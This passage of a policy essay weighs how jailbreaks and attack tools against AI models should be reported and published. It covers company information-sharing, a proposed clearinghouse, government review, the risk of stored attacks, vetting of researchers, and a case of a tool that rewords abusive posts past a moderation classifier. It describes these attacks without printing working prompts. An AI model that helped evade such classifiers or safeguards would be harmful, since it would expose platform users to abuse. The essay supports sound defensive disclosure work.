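Sharing among companies also doesn't inform the government. Amazon and Anthropic both belong to the Forum, yet officials learned of the Fable 5 jailbreak only by chance. The Forum's issue brief on incident reporting (Frontier Model Forum, 2026) describes voluntary briefings of government agencies, which may be informal and depend on what both sides think is useful to share. This arrangement works when the two sides have good relations, but they didn't in June.

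### Independence, speed and the danger of a large store of attacks

The companies control the Forum's exchange, so it is the least independent of these arrangements. The proposed clearinghouse would be separate from the companies but would take their money and build its grading scale with their input. That may be acceptable if they can't withdraw funding after a bad grade. CAISI and the NSA don't sell models, but they have interests of their own, and the NSA, as an intelligence agency, might want to use a jailbreak it is supposed to help fix. CERT/CC belongs to a university, though the US government relies on its VINCE platform.

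A direct exchange between companies can be very fast, because nobody has to assess the report first. Grading adds time, and the government process would probably be slowest, since it involves reproducing an attack and trying variants on several models. In June the government restricted Fable 5 about a day after hearing of the jailbreak, and a proper assessment might have taken longer. The raw report could go to affected companies immediately and be graded afterwards.

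Any body that collects jailbreaks also becomes a target. Its danger at any moment depends on how many of the attacks it holds still work. If $r$ is the number of new attacks it receives each week and $t$ is the average number of weeks before an attack stops working, then over time

$$\text{working attacks in the store} = r \times t$$

A clearinghouse's store of jailbreaks would stay useful to a thief for longer than a store of ordinary software flaws, most of which stop being useful as users install patches. Many of the weaknesses that jailbreaks exploit have no complete fix, and copies of open-weight models never change. For example, if a clearinghouse received five attacks a week (an invented rate), it would hold about 20 working attacks if companies fixed each one in four weeks, and 150 if the attacks lasted 30 weeks.

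The clearinghouse could delete each prompt once the companies had it, but then it couldn't check later whether a fix still worked, or host the shared datasets that Barton-Cooper and Gleave want it to provide for training classifiers. The government process has a similar problem, because producing variants of every reported attack would leave CAISI and the NSA with something very like an attack toolkit.

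FLARE-AI keeps no copy of the reports. The paper presents this as a partial answer to the risk that centralized information about flaws would attract attackers. However, sending one report to a dozen organisations creates a dozen copies, and the attack is only as secure as the least careful recipient keeps it. For a serious jailbreak, it would be better to send everyone a general description and give the working prompt only to companies that need it.

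### Rules on publication itself

Reporting systems mostly affect what happens before publication. The funder, the researchers' university, the conference or whoever distributes the tool could set a rule on publication itself, and each becomes involved at a different stage.

A funder could require a release plan in the application and pay the last part of a grant only if the group followed it. Applicants would write the plan early enough to change the project's design, and losing money is a real penalty. But nobody knows at that stage how well the tool will work, so the plan would need a second review once there were results. The condition also wouldn't apply to companies that pay for their own research or people who work without a grant.

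University ethics boards could review a tool before its release, as Kaffee and colleagues suggest in their checklist. A board could see the program and talk to its developers, but it would need members who understand attacks on models. Otherwise, it might approve every tool or refuse any tool with the word "attack" in its title.

Conferences could let their ethics committees help decide which artifacts authors release and when. But the tool may already be online by the time a committee decides, as TrojFill's unredacted files apparently were. To prevent this, a conference would have to require authors to keep sensitive artifacts private from submission onwards, and authors could still post everything if their paper were rejected.

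Vetted researchers would get access after review, when the tool is ready to share. Longpre and colleagues proposed a similar system for models, in which universities, nonprofits or NAIRR, a US programme that provides researchers with computing resources, would approve people on a company's behalf. Each organisation would have its own access keys and be responsible for any misuse connected to them. The same approach could work for an attack tool that runs on a server the organisation controls. It would work less well for code that people download, because a leaked copy may not show who leaked it.

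### Would gatekeeping favour insiders?

Vetting tends to help people who already have connections. Longpre and colleagues report a strong impression among researchers that knowing someone at OpenAI made it easier to get into its access programmes, while applicants without contacts might never get an answer. Barton-Cooper and Gleave have also needed personal contacts to get their findings noticed. If conferences or funders restricted attack tools in the same way, a well-known laboratory would probably get them before an independent researcher or the moderator of a small forum.

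One proposal is to have an outside organisation, rather than the companies, choose which researchers get access. The University of Michigan already acts as an intermediary for research on Meta's social media data, which suggests that such an arrangement is practical. But the intermediary would also be a gatekeeper, and if it has to answer for misuse, it will be wary of researchers it doesn't know. Longpre and colleagues accept that companies might choose only a few partners, and want NAIRR to help build a broader network.

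They also suggest judging people by what they do instead of who they are. Their legal safe harbor would protect anyone who follows the rules, with no need to apply beforehand. This is a strong reply for testing, because a company can suspend an account that breaks the rules and restore one it suspended by mistake. It doesn't work for releasing a tool, because nobody can take the code back from a person who turns out to be a harasser, so anyone who wants to restrict a tool has to choose the recipients in advance.

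Published criteria, reasons for each refusal and an independent appeal would make that choice fairer. They would also cost money and take time, which is a reason to restrict only tools that add a lot to what attackers can already do.

### What the schemes would require for the rewording tool

The university group's program is a hard case for these proposals because it attacks a moderation classifier and produces new attacks every time it runs. The table shows how each scheme would apply if the platform and the relevant bodies had adopted it.

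| Scheme | What the group would have to do | Effect on releasing the code |
|---|---|---|
| Safe harbor | Test within the platform's rules, report promptly and keep the details confidential, usually for 90 days | Delay |
| Disclosure Coordination Center | Send one report with the tool's success rate and wait for the date the center sets | Delay, possibly with extensions |
| FLARE-AI | Report the weakness, say that it could be misused, and choose the recipients | None |
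| Independent clearinghouse | Prove its identity and submit the attack for grading, if the clearinghouse accepts attacks on classifiers | Delay, with limits on publishing full prompts |
| Government process | Probably nothing, since abusive posts are far from the weapons and cyberattacks that worry officials | None, unless officials took up the case |
| Frontier Model Forum | Nothing, since only companies can join | None |

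FLARE-AI is aimed at general-purpose systems, but its form accepts reports on any AI system. The group would answer that someone could exploit the weakness but that it hasn't caused harm as far as the group knows. It should attach a few reworded posts and the success rate, and offer the code separately to the platform. If it attached the code, every organisation it selected would get a working copy.

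The form does ask about publication. The entries in *FLARE-AI*'s sample report cover whether the reporter intends to disclose the flaw, how soon and through which channels. They don't distinguish a paper that describes the weakness from a program that exploits it. A recipient could learn that the group plans to publish within 30 days without learning that the paper will come with 5,000 ready-made posts.

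Barton-Cooper and Gleave come closer to distinguishing between artifacts, because the confidentiality agreements they propose treat prompts and harmful answers differently from a general description. For the rewording tool, such an agreement would keep the 5,000 posts confidential but allow the finding to be shared. They don't specify how to treat the code, although someone who had it could generate replacement posts in an afternoon.

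A reporting system could cover tools by asking for a list of the planned artifacts, with a date and an intended audience for each. It could also keep using the tool after the first fix. If the Disclosure Coordination Center ran the group's program after every retraining, it would see whether the share of posts getting through fell from 60% to 40% or to 2%, and could use that figure to decide about releasing the code. The platform would have a reason to keep improving its classifier, and the group would get a better-informed decision than a date chosen before anyone knew how well the fix would work.
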